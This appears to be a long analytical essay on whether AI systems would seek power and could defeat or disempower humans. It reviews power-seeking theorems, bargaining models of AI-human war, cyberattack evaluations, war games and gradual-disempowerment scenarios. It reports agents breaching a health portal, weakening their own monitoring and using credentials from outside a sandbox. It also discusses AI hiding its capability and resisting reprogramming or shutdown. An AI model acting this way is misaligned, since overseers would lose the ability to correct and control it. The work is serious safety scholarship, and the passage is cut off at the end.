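Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the name *instrumental convergence* to the general idea that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Energy and matter are the clearest case, because advanced technology could turn them into almost anything. Even a modest goal might never be finished. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then keep using resources to recheck the count. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if using more resources has no downside for it and it has nothing better to do.

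Bostrom limits his prediction of unlimited acquisition to a superintelligent agent that has no serious rivals and has the technology to gather resources very easily, conditions that later summaries often omit. An agent that lacks such technology, or faces others as powerful as itself, may find that acquiring more isn't worth it.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of the argument into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between states that each give it a reward, and it follows the best possible plan for collecting rewards over time. Suppose it can either shut down for good or enter a room where it can stay in either of two places. There are six ways to assign any three different rewards, say 1, 2 and 5, to shutdown and the two places. Shutdown gets the 5 in only two of them. In the other four, an agent that cares enough about the long run does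 best by staying on.

The theorem generalises this counting. If one option leads to a set of possible futures that contains a relabelled copy of the futures another option leads to, then the first option is optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards. Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in a state as

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which it can no longer affect. γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives each step relative to the one before. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, because it gets the same random reward forever. An agent that can choose between two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two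 random numbers. With nine places, its power would be 9/10.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthened the result. In the original paper's main example, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three quarters of the arrangements, not just half. In environments with many more possible futures, the share could be far higher.

These theorems are about staying switched on and keeping options open. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that far-sighted optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. The theorems also assume optimal plans, whereas real AI systems do whatever their training led them to do.

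### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Such agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Only the last of these claims would make instrumental convergence an existential threat, and it doesn't follow from the others. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Grace and Young noted that powerful states don't always destroy weaker ones either. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest a similar reason for this, which is that a state may care at least a little about people elsewhere.

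Thorstad also questions whether counting arrangements of rewards can predict behaviour. Suppose developers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most arrangements of the rewards. Then either developers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would treat all the states in Dreamland as much the same. In the second case, the number of states is a bad guide to what agents will do, including whether they will avoid shutdown.

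A related objection is that agents don't get their values at random. There are far more ways to harm an old woman crossing the road than to help her, so most rearrangements of a kind person's values would favour harming her. Nobody concludes that kind people are kind by luck, because upbringing doesn't shuffle values at random. Thorstad thinks AI training doesn't either, and expects capable systems to understand what people mean. For example, when Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research, it refused for sensible moral reasons.

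The objection about training is stronger than the example. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it will act when a forbidden shortcut would help it finish a job. Training can also favour power-seeking even if nobody chooses values at random. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that gaining power often produces useful results, which developers reward. If they penalise the power-seeking they notice, they may end up rewarding agents that seek power discreetly.

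### Gallow's objections and Tarsney's reply

Thorstad thinks agents' values will not be random. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes for the sake of argument that they will be, and still finds little support for Bostrom's list. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires people know nothing about. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, yet few try to become one, because trying takes too much time and might fail. Similarly, Sia might want to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, in which case hoarding resources first would only delay the delivery.

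Gallow then proves that, for any two courses of action in a one-off decision, randomly chosen desires are as likely to favour the first as the second. They are as likely to favour seizing the power station as leaving it alone. This differs from Turner and colleagues' result partly because their agent cares only about which states it visits, while Gallow lets Sia care about everything that happens, including how she gets what she wants. An agent that can also dislike stealing has as many possible reasons to leave the power station alone as to seize it.

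Gallow finds three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to preserve her own desires in many situations, and to keep further choices open. Suppose she is offered five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. The first has a one in five chance of being her favourite, so four times out of five she will wait.

But keeping choices open is not the same as staying alive or gathering resources. In a game Gallow describes, Sia can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Random desires tend to favour roulette because it leads to more possible choices.

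Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea against Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that it can bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose an option that allows everything another does and more. Survival is usually such an option, because an agent that survives can still do nothing and let events run as they would have without it. The Dreamland trick doesn't work against this definition, since an agent in Dreamland can't do what it could have done outside. Tarsney considers the case for resources weaker, because it assumes that resources help with every possible goal.

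In most real choices, each option allows something that the other rules out, so which one gives more power depends on what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, with the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that wants to avoid one outcome and likes the others equally should choose the first option. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the second, because the first would give that outcome only a 1/3 chance.

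Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would give them almost every other option. It would be much less useful in a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices. The argument is therefore strongest for an agent already close to winning a conflict, and weak for the AI agents that companies deploy today.

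Tarsney also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If everyone at a table will defer to anyone who objects to the pizza toppings, each person has complete power over the order. Power becomes at least partly a rival good when agents want different things and won't give way. So an argument that AI agents would seek power is not an argument that they would outcompete people unless their goals conflict with what people want.

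Even Gallow's result may be less reassuring than it sounds because, as Tarsney remarks, an even chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. But the even chance comes from assuming random desires, which Gallow grants only for the sake of argument. Gallow concludes that we need empirical work on the desires AI systems actually have.

### Evidence of taking: agents that exceed their permissions

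Some of that evidence now exists. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the country's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. OpenAI later described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face, which Lo and Zhao cite, is also part of this evidence.

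People and agents each made some of the decisions in these cases. People set the agents to work and gave them the tools, but as far as the published accounts show, nobody told the agents to enter the portal or weaken the monitoring. Wrongdoing is less clear-cut in the monitoring cases, because the agents had instructions that they read too broadly. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

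Tests give some idea of how common such behaviour is. Anthropic ran its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This suggests that developers can greatly reduce the behaviour. But the newer model was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in real use.

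The published cases suggest that a model's good moral understanding isn't enough to stop it from taking what it hasn't been given. The agents mostly took access. None deprived anyone of land or food, and none was shown accumulating resources without limit. The cases are evidence for the second of Thorstad's three claims, that agents will sometimes pursue useful means against people's wishes, but only weak evidence for the third.

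### Would AI systems need what people need?

A different objection is that AI systems would have little reason to exhaust the resources people live on. In a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that AI does not compete with humans for resources, because humans supply its energy, raw materials, chips and networks. A superintelligent AI would presumably realise this and try to keep people alive, much as people have reason to protect the plants that produce their oxygen. They think mutualism, in which both sides benefit, is much more likely than competition.

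They make an exception for a world in which mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centres all run without people. An AI might then decide that humans were "superfluous or a drain on resources". But they expect full automation to take a long time, partly because robotics advances more slowly than software, and they think people would have a chance to intervene at each major step.

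A critic of the essay accepted that AI depends on people for now, but argued that countries and companies have strong incentives to hand more and more infrastructure over to AI, because those that hold back may fall behind. Opportunities to intervene help only if someone is willing to take them. The critic added that people could still be needed after losing control, since AI systems could keep them around merely as a resource.

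AI systems could also depend on some humans without depending on all of them. If they needed 50 million engineers, miners and technicians to keep running, they would have a reason to keep those people and their families fed, but not the other eight billion people. As automation advanced, people would start losing this protection long before AI systems could run without any human workers.

The essay's argument is about AI systems as independent rivals, so it barely covers how their owners can outbid other people for resources. A data centre that depends entirely on human engineers can still raise a town's electricity price, because the company that owns it competes with residents for power. Mutualism between an AI system and its owner does not protect the neighbours from higher prices.

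AI systems with advanced technology could arguably find plenty of resources beyond Earth. The planet receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could build solar collectors in space would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth to humans. This is a good reason to expect that even slight concern for people would be enough for AI systems to do so once such technology is cheap. Until then, the cheapest resources are on Earth, where the mines, factories and power lines already are. Bostrom's account of expansion into space also begins with the home planet.

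In the Lotka–Volterra equations, expansion into space would lower α, the overlap in resource use, because each AI would use less of what humans need. It would also raise K_A, the number of AIs that could exist. Humans would be safer only if the overlap shrank faster than the number of AIs grew, which would depend on how much of the expansion took place on Earth.

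## Winning a conflict against humans

AI systems that tried to seize farmland or power stations would have to overcome the people defending those resources. The two sides would be in *strategic competition*, in which each chooses its actions with the other's response in mind and one can impose an outcome on the other. A company that outbids a town for electricity can't impose an outcome this way, because it gets only what somebody agrees to sell.

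Anyone who predicts that AI will defeat humans has to show that AI systems would have a reason to fight and that they could win. These are separate claims. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but didn't use them to conquer its rivals. Japan attacked the United States in 1941, although some of its own commanders doubted that it could win a long war.

### Why rivals usually make a deal

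The political scientist Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* that a war needs explaining even when two powerful parties want the same thing. War is destructive and risky, so there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer.

Suppose humans and an AI system dispute a prize worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, even if it won. Each can therefore expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from war, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than 0.4. If the AI's chance of winning is 0.9, it will insist on at least 0.8, and humans can get at most 0.2. A stronger AI gets a better deal, but neither its strength nor a conflict of goals causes a war. Instrumental convergence might explain why AI systems and people would want the same resources, but not why they would fail to divide them.

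In Fearon's theory, rational rivals fight only if something prevents a deal. One possible obstacle is that each side has *private information* about its own strength. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.7, humans put theirs at 0.6, and each side would give up 0.1 of the prize to avoid fighting. The AI will then demand at least 0.6 of the prize and humans at least 0.5, which adds up to more than the whole. They can't simply tell each other what they know, because each side could get better terms by lying.

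An *indivisible prize*, such as control of a single off switch, is hard to share and can also prevent a peaceful settlement. The two sides could draw lots for it, with odds that match their chances in a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser of the draw might not accept the result. This is an example of the third obstacle, an *inability to commit*, which is the most important one for AI.

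### When one side is growing stronger

Suppose humans and an AI system divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The AI's chance of winning a war is 0.2 in the first period and 0.8 in the second. A war in the first period settles who gets both prizes, and it reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period.

| What humans do | Period 1 | Period 2 | Total for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight at once | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 1.4 |
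| Keep the peace, on the best possible terms | 1 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 1.3 |

Even if the AI lets humans have the whole first prize, it can expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war in the second period, so it won't accept less than that. Humans, as the side losing ground, therefore do better by attacking at once.

Both sides would do better if humans took the whole first prize and the AI took only 0.55 of the second. Humans would end up with 1.45 instead of 1.4, and the AI with 0.55 instead of the 0.2 it can expect from an early war. But the AI could get 0.7 by fighting in the second period, so humans have no reason to believe a promise to take less.

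If the AI's chance of winning rises from p₁ to p₂ and war costs each side c per period, humans gain by fighting at once when

p₂ − 2p₁ > 3c

In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.3. If the AI's later chance were only 0.7, or its chance today were already 0.3, humans would have no reason to attack. The danger arises when an AI is weak now but will soon be much stronger.

The example applies only once an AI system can resist well enough that shutting it down would involve significant losses and might fail. Until then, "fighting" could just mean switching the AI off. Developers routinely retire AI models with little difficulty, and this isn't considered war.

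### Goldstein's argument that war is likely

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humans. The argument doesn't cover much stronger systems, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power grows, and so has less reason to bargain.

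Goldstein expects the two sides to misjudge their chances. Nobody can convert a score on an AI benchmark into a probability of victory. There has never been a war between humans and AI, biological weapons probably wouldn't harm software, and the fighting might be mostly over computer networks. These facts make the outcome uncertain, but the two sides could still agree that the odds are even. Goldstein expects them to disagree because AI systems may analyse evidence differently and many people assume AI will always be docile. People who think they are certain to win won't see any need to bargain.

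Bluffing could make this worse. Rulers often exaggerate their strength to get better terms, but an AI system would have a reason to appear weaker if it expected humans to halt it once they knew how capable it was. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) proves a version of this. If hiding is easy enough and highly capable systems are not too common, all of them hide their capability, including those that share human values. Catching a system hiding its capability would then show that it was trying to keep operating, but not that it was misaligned.

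Power shifts are the second cause of war in Goldstein's argument. More data and computing power make AI more capable, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI increasingly helps to improve AI. Sudden shifts are more dangerous than gradual ones, as adding a third period to the example shows. If the AI's chance of winning rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.8, humans can get up to 2.2 from peace and only 2.1 from fighting at once. If it jumps to 0.8 in the second period and stays there, humans can get at most 1.6 from peace, which is less than the 2.1 from fighting at once. This supports Goldstein's proposal to limit how fast AI capabilities grow, since the limit could preserve peace even if the AI eventually became just as strong.

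Some deals would themselves shift power. An AI system would become weaker by accepting an off switch and stronger by winning the right to improve itself. Goldstein compares such deals to disputes over strategic high ground, where whoever gets the territory can use it to demand more.

The third cause explains why a war might escalate. Goldstein describes a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one side chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should choose limited war only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

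Human enemies often contain a conflict by observing limits that both sides can recognise, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AI systems might have no territory and no civilians, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein therefore suggests giving AI systems territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect.

Goldstein's argument gives reasons why a deal might fail, but not the probability of war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that such obstacles are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether war breaks out in a particular case is partly a matter of chance. Rivals have often been unsure of each other's strength without going to war.

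### Keeping the peace through trade

The legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein have proposed a legal remedy. In today's law, AI systems are the property of the companies that make them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that an AI system that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less to the owner than one that shares 80%. The owner therefore wants to replace or reprogram it, and the system has a reason to resist, because it can't pursue its goals after either. Salib and Goldstein model the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. These made-up payoffs have that structure, with the humans' payoff first:

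| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Threatening the AI with punishment would achieve little, since it already expects humans to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein also reject giving AI only a right not to be shut down. Humans couldn't credibly promise to respect that right as AI grew more capable, and anything the AI gained from it would be a loss for humans.

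They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as companies can. A contract in which humans and AI promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But courts can enforce small deals. For example, people might give an AI system computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. Both sides gain from each deal, and war would end all future deals.

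If trade adds 2 to each side's payoff when both keep the peace, mutual peace is worth 5, and neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But attacking is still the best response to an attack, so a side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. If trade adds 10, the threshold falls to 10%. Trade makes peace possible with less trust but doesn't guarantee it, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

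The example of computing power is in tension with Goldstein's other paper. Computing power makes an AI system more capable, so offering it to the system as compensation is one of the deals that shift power. In the two-period example, humans who compensate the AI this way in the first period raise its chance of winning in the second. Property rights have the same drawback, because an AI system could spend its earnings on what it would need in a war.

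The proposal also depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage could preserve gains from trade even after AI surpasses people at every valuable task, but those gains could become very small. In the payoff table, once trade adds less than 1 to the AI's payoff, attacking is again its best choice whatever humans do, even if humans still gain a great deal from trade. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans".

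### What happens when AI no longer needs people

In Mohseni's model, how much humans could get from an AI that doesn't care about them depends on the AI's *independence*, θ, the fraction of its productivity that would remain if people stopped cooperating. At θ = 0.7, human cooperation is worth 30% of the AI's output, so the AI will give up at most 30% of all resources to keep it.

Capability doesn't affect this calculation, because being more capable raises an AI's output by the same proportion with or without human help. An AI that relies on people to run its power stations still has to pay them, even if it outperforms them at everything, whereas a less capable AI that can run its own power stations doesn't have to.

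Humans might not need a large share to be as well off as they were before AI. In the version of the model that Mohseni uses for calculations, if AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need only a tenth of them. They can get what they need from an uncaring AI only if

share humans need < (1 − θ) + γ

where γ is the damage people could do to the AI if the two sides failed to agree, as a fraction of the most it could produce. At θ = 0.95 and with no ability to do damage, humans can get at most 5% of resources, half of what they need in this example. If they could also destroy a tenth of the AI's output, they could hold out for up to 15%. But this threat fades as the AI economy grows. Damage worth 10 units is 10% of an output of 100, but only 0.1% of an output of 10,000.

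Peace may therefore be little better for humans than defeat. Bargaining guarantees them only what they would get if talks failed, which could be much less than they had before AI. A treaty that both sides prefer to war could still disempower humans. It could also benefit some people and harm the rest. If an AI needs something that several groups can supply, such as electricity, the groups will undercut one another until none of them gains anything from the deal. Only a group that controls something the AI needs and can't get elsewhere has much leverage.

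Mohseni doubts that legal rights could solve this, because rights support trade only while trading is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules. Someone would also have to enforce the law once humans no longer can. If the enforcer is another AI, the outcome depends on how much that AI cares about people.

By contrast, Barnett has argued that an AI that doesn't need humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything of theirs, but they would lose to an AI that could always use more land and energy. Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable. People could keep their leverage if new tasks for them keep appearing.

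Under the model, it is better to make agreements early. An AI can gain from binding itself to fair terms if humans would otherwise halt its development, but it would not have this reason later. Nobody has yet shown how to hold an AI to such terms when it may one day outwit whoever enforces them.

### What it would take to win

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to overcome all opposition. Its holder could be an AI system, or a company or state that controls one.

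Whether anyone gets such a lead depends partly on the speed of progress. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons have been doing. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival then leads by a factor of about three. If the measure doubled every two weeks, the same developer would lead by a factor of about 8,000. Slow progress makes it more likely that several AI systems of similar strength will exist at once, and some of them might side with humans.

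Even with a very large lead in intelligence, AI systems would also have to work together, affect the physical world and survive afterwards to win a war against humans.

*Coordination.* A million copies of an AI system threaten a state only if enough of them act together. In an example Goldstein takes from the economist Thomas Schelling, one man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if nobody in the mob will go first. Goldstein suggests that AI systems could learn to cooperate in stages, starting with strikes against companies that use AI labour, then pooling money for research, and eventually setting up their own police and taxes. They might not need a government, since most wars today are civil wars and guerrilla fighters are often poorly organised. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that hundreds of agents can already join in a forbidden project, but breaking into one company is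 much easier than keeping up a campaign against states that fight back. Goldstein recommends building AI systems to many different designs, which might make it harder for them to cooperate.

To win a conflict against humans, AI systems would need robots or weapons they could control, or people to act for them. Software can shut down a power grid, but it can't occupy the power station or stop engineers from restarting the grid by hand. AI systems could hire or deceive some people, and others might help because they expected to be on the winning side. Goldstein lists cyberattacks, drone attacks and chemical or biological terrorism among the dangerous actions for AI systems of roughly human-level power. Chemical or biological terrorism could kill huge numbers of people without an army, but it would also kill the people who keep data centres running.

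*Independence from human-run infrastructure.* As long as AI systems rely on people for electricity and chips, destroying the human economy would cut off their own supply. They could still win by taking control of the workers they need, which would disempower humanity rather than drive it extinct. An AI that can do without people also has less to lose from a war with them.

### How well AI performs in cyberattacks

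Researchers have tested cyberattacks more than any other means AI systems could use in a conflict. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's hardest test so far. The test network, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The institute gave it strong security and did not deliberately include a route for the models to find.

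OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The UK institute that ran the test had spent five months building the network and expected it to withstand attacks for much longer. A model had first completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April.

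The conditions favoured the attackers in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes:

- The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- Automatic protection software was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- A configuration error gave the models better starting access than the institute had intended.
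- The network was small, had no real users and lacked one of the usual security features.

The lack of defenders matters most for a claim about conflict, because strategic competition depends on how each side responds to the other. Zero Energy was a difficult obstacle, but it couldn't respond to the attack. Even the fastest run took more than five hours, and a security team that noticed the attack in that time could have disconnected the machines. Defenders can also use the same models. At $168 a run, a company could have an AI system attack its own network every week and then fix the weaknesses it found. The result is strong evidence that AI can break into well-protected systems without human help, but it doesn't show whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI.

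OpenAI rates both models as "Critical", the threshold above "High" in its safety framework. OpenAI says a model can reach this threshold by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. The UK institute considers its results consistent with that rating. The security company Irregular got more mixed results when it tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category, "Elite".

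In both tests, people told the models what to attack. They provide evidence of ability, but not of any reason to fight.

### How AI behaves in simulated crises

War games provide some evidence about whether AI systems would choose to fight. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with five language models. Over a simulated 14-day crisis, AI agents responded to one another by choosing from 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a conflict. All the models were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes with nuclear weapons, and none calmed the crisis over the course of a game. The researchers found no pattern that predicted when a model would escalate.

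In a second experiment in the same paper, a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the tendency to escalate depends on how developers build and train a model. The paper also found that two simple, non-technical interventions substantially reduced escalation in a repeat of the first experiment. Neither experiment involved anything a model could lose, and choosing "attack" from a menu is very different from organising an attack.

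Newer models reason about their opponents in more detail. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three leading models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They signalled actions they didn't intend to take, and tried to work out what the other side believed. No model gave in or withdrew, even under severe pressure, though some reduced the level of violence. These results are evidence of the strategic reasoning that Goldstein's argument requires, but models might behave differently if they believed the weapons were real. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such tests to decisions about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, which involve restraint as much as escalation.

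In all these games the models acted for human states, so their choices are more relevant to a government that asks AI for advice in a crisis than to a war between AI and humanity. An AI system fighting for itself would have different things to lose, such as its copies and computing power, and its opponents would be people who could try to switch it off. The games also can't measure a model's ability to win, because their designers decided in advance what each action would achieve.

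## Competition between people who use AI and people who do not

The models in those war games acted for human governments. A real government might hand the same decisions to AI if it expected its enemies to do so, because an army that waits for officers to approve every move could lose to one whose AI reacts in seconds. In this kind of competition, firms, armies or states use AI to beat their rivals, and those that keep people in charge lose. This can happen even if the AI systems want nothing and do exactly what their owners ask.

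*Delegating* to AI means letting it decide without a person checking. Loan officers who use AI to summarise applications are not delegating, because they still decide who gets a loan. Competition between people who use AI and people who do not takes control away from people only if firms that delegate beat firms that use AI without delegating.

### Why firms might stop checking

That could happen in five steps:

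1. An AI system becomes able to make some decision, such as whether to approve a loan, faster or more cheaply than the staff who make it now.
2. A bank that lets the system decide cuts its costs, answers customers sooner and gains market share.
3. Other banks copy it or shrink.
4. Once every bank uses AI, human oversight is one of the few costs left to cut, so some banks cut it.
5. The people who used to make the decisions leave or lose their skills. Going back would mean training new ones while competitors carried on without them.

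Suppose a bank's AI takes one minute to assess a loan and a person takes 30 minutes to check the result. If the bank checks every result, each loan takes 31 minutes. That is much faster than competitors that take two days without AI, but 31 times slower than competitors that use AI and don't check.

Firms can end up in this position even if none of them likes it. For example, two firms might each have sales of 50 and spend 5 on human oversight. If only one firm drops oversight, it takes 20 in sales from the other. Each firm that drops oversight also reduces both firms' profits by 10, for instance because its errors make customers distrust the whole industry. The table gives each firm's profit, with firm A's first.

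| | Firm B keeps oversight | Firm B drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps oversight** | 45, 45 | 15, 60 |
| **Firm A drops oversight** | 60, 15 | 30, 30 |

Each firm earns 45 if both keep oversight and 30 if both drop it. But whatever the other does, each earns 15 more by dropping oversight, so both drop it. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Salib and Goldstein see between humans and AI, except that here people run both firms.

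The result depends on how much business a firm wins by dropping oversight. If the firm won less than 5 in sales instead of 20, both firms would do better to keep oversight. Many firms are probably still in that position. None of the models in Hong's tests met the standard for an employee, and a firm that stopped checking such a system could easily lose more through mistakes than it saved.

### From better decisions to lost control

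People could also lose control without any rivals, by handing decisions to AI because it decides better than they do, as in Grace and Young's comparison with Henry VI. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* gives the example of driving, where human control may soon become a disadvantage and rare. It adds that AI might think better, cost less or work faster than humans.

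This argument overlooks that people might want to keep making the decisions they care about, even if AI would make better ones. When their rivals use AI, people who keep those decisions lose customers or battles. Under competition, AI also doesn't need to make better decisions than people to replace them, since slightly worse decisions at a hundredth of the price could be enough.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes what would go wrong afterwards. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects AI to be much better at goals people can measure quickly than at goals they can't. A company can find out by trial and error which message makes a customer buy, but not which purchase the customer will be glad of in ten years. Police forces could reduce the number of reported crimes by suppressing complaints. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but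 their advisers would manipulate them into thinking their money was affecting the world.

For a while, people would notice such problems and fix them. Eventually the system would become too complicated for people to reason about unaided, and the repairs would themselves depend on AI that pursues measurable goals. States that slowed down would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Since people really would be getting richer for a time, informed observers might disagree about whether anything was wrong.

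On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people could not simply undo the change. Once they had delegated work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they would have no other way to get it done, and the AIs could stop them from trying to take the work back.

Christiano's scenario is only partly about competition between people. It describes what happens if developers fail to build AI that really tries to do what its users intend, and manipulative advisers are an example of that failure. In a second part, AI systems that seek influence spread by making themselves useful, until a war or natural disaster sets off a cascade of failures from which people can't recover. That part relies on selection among AI systems and, in the end, on force. One reader objected that the essay's wording obscures the role of force, because by then any serious army would consist of robots.

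### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) puts more of the blame on the market. In the main story, software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing start trading mostly with one another because they negotiate faster than firms run by people. Together they form a "production web" that needs no outside suppliers.

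The workers retire on generous terms and goods become very cheap. Courts have little to object to, because under competition law they look for harm to consumers. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people agree that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need.

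Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating to keep up with their customers, but the ending stays the same. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Competitive pressure similarly keeps firms moving in the same direction, so correcting one company or AI system would achieve little if the others carried on. Critch would also reduce the pressure itself and create ways for rivals to cooperate.

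A military scenario shows that a human in the loop may not be in control. Two countries use AI to detect attacks, and each threatens total retaliation. In one variant, the machines retaliate automatically. In another, officers launch the retaliation, but they have standing orders to act on the system's warnings, so a false alarm leads to the same war.

The production web is less convincing as a story about obedient AI. A firm whose AI served its shareholders could automate just as fully and produce just as much without harming the drinking water, because its shareholders need that water too. For the story to end badly, the AI must pursue something other than what the owners want, or each owner must expect the damage to happen anyway and prefer to share in the profits. The payoff table describes the second possibility. It would apply to water if each of 1,000 firms gained 1 by polluting a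 river and caused 5 in damage, spread evenly across all the firms. Each firm's own pollution would cost it only 0.005, but if all 1,000 polluted, each would suffer 5 in damage. Governments have dealt with many problems of this kind, so Critch's story also depends on governments failing to keep up.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument, which requires neither a sudden jump in AI capabilities nor an AI system that seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but more because none of them can function without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has needed people.

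| | What people contribute now | What that gives them | If AI contributes it instead |
|---|---|---|---|
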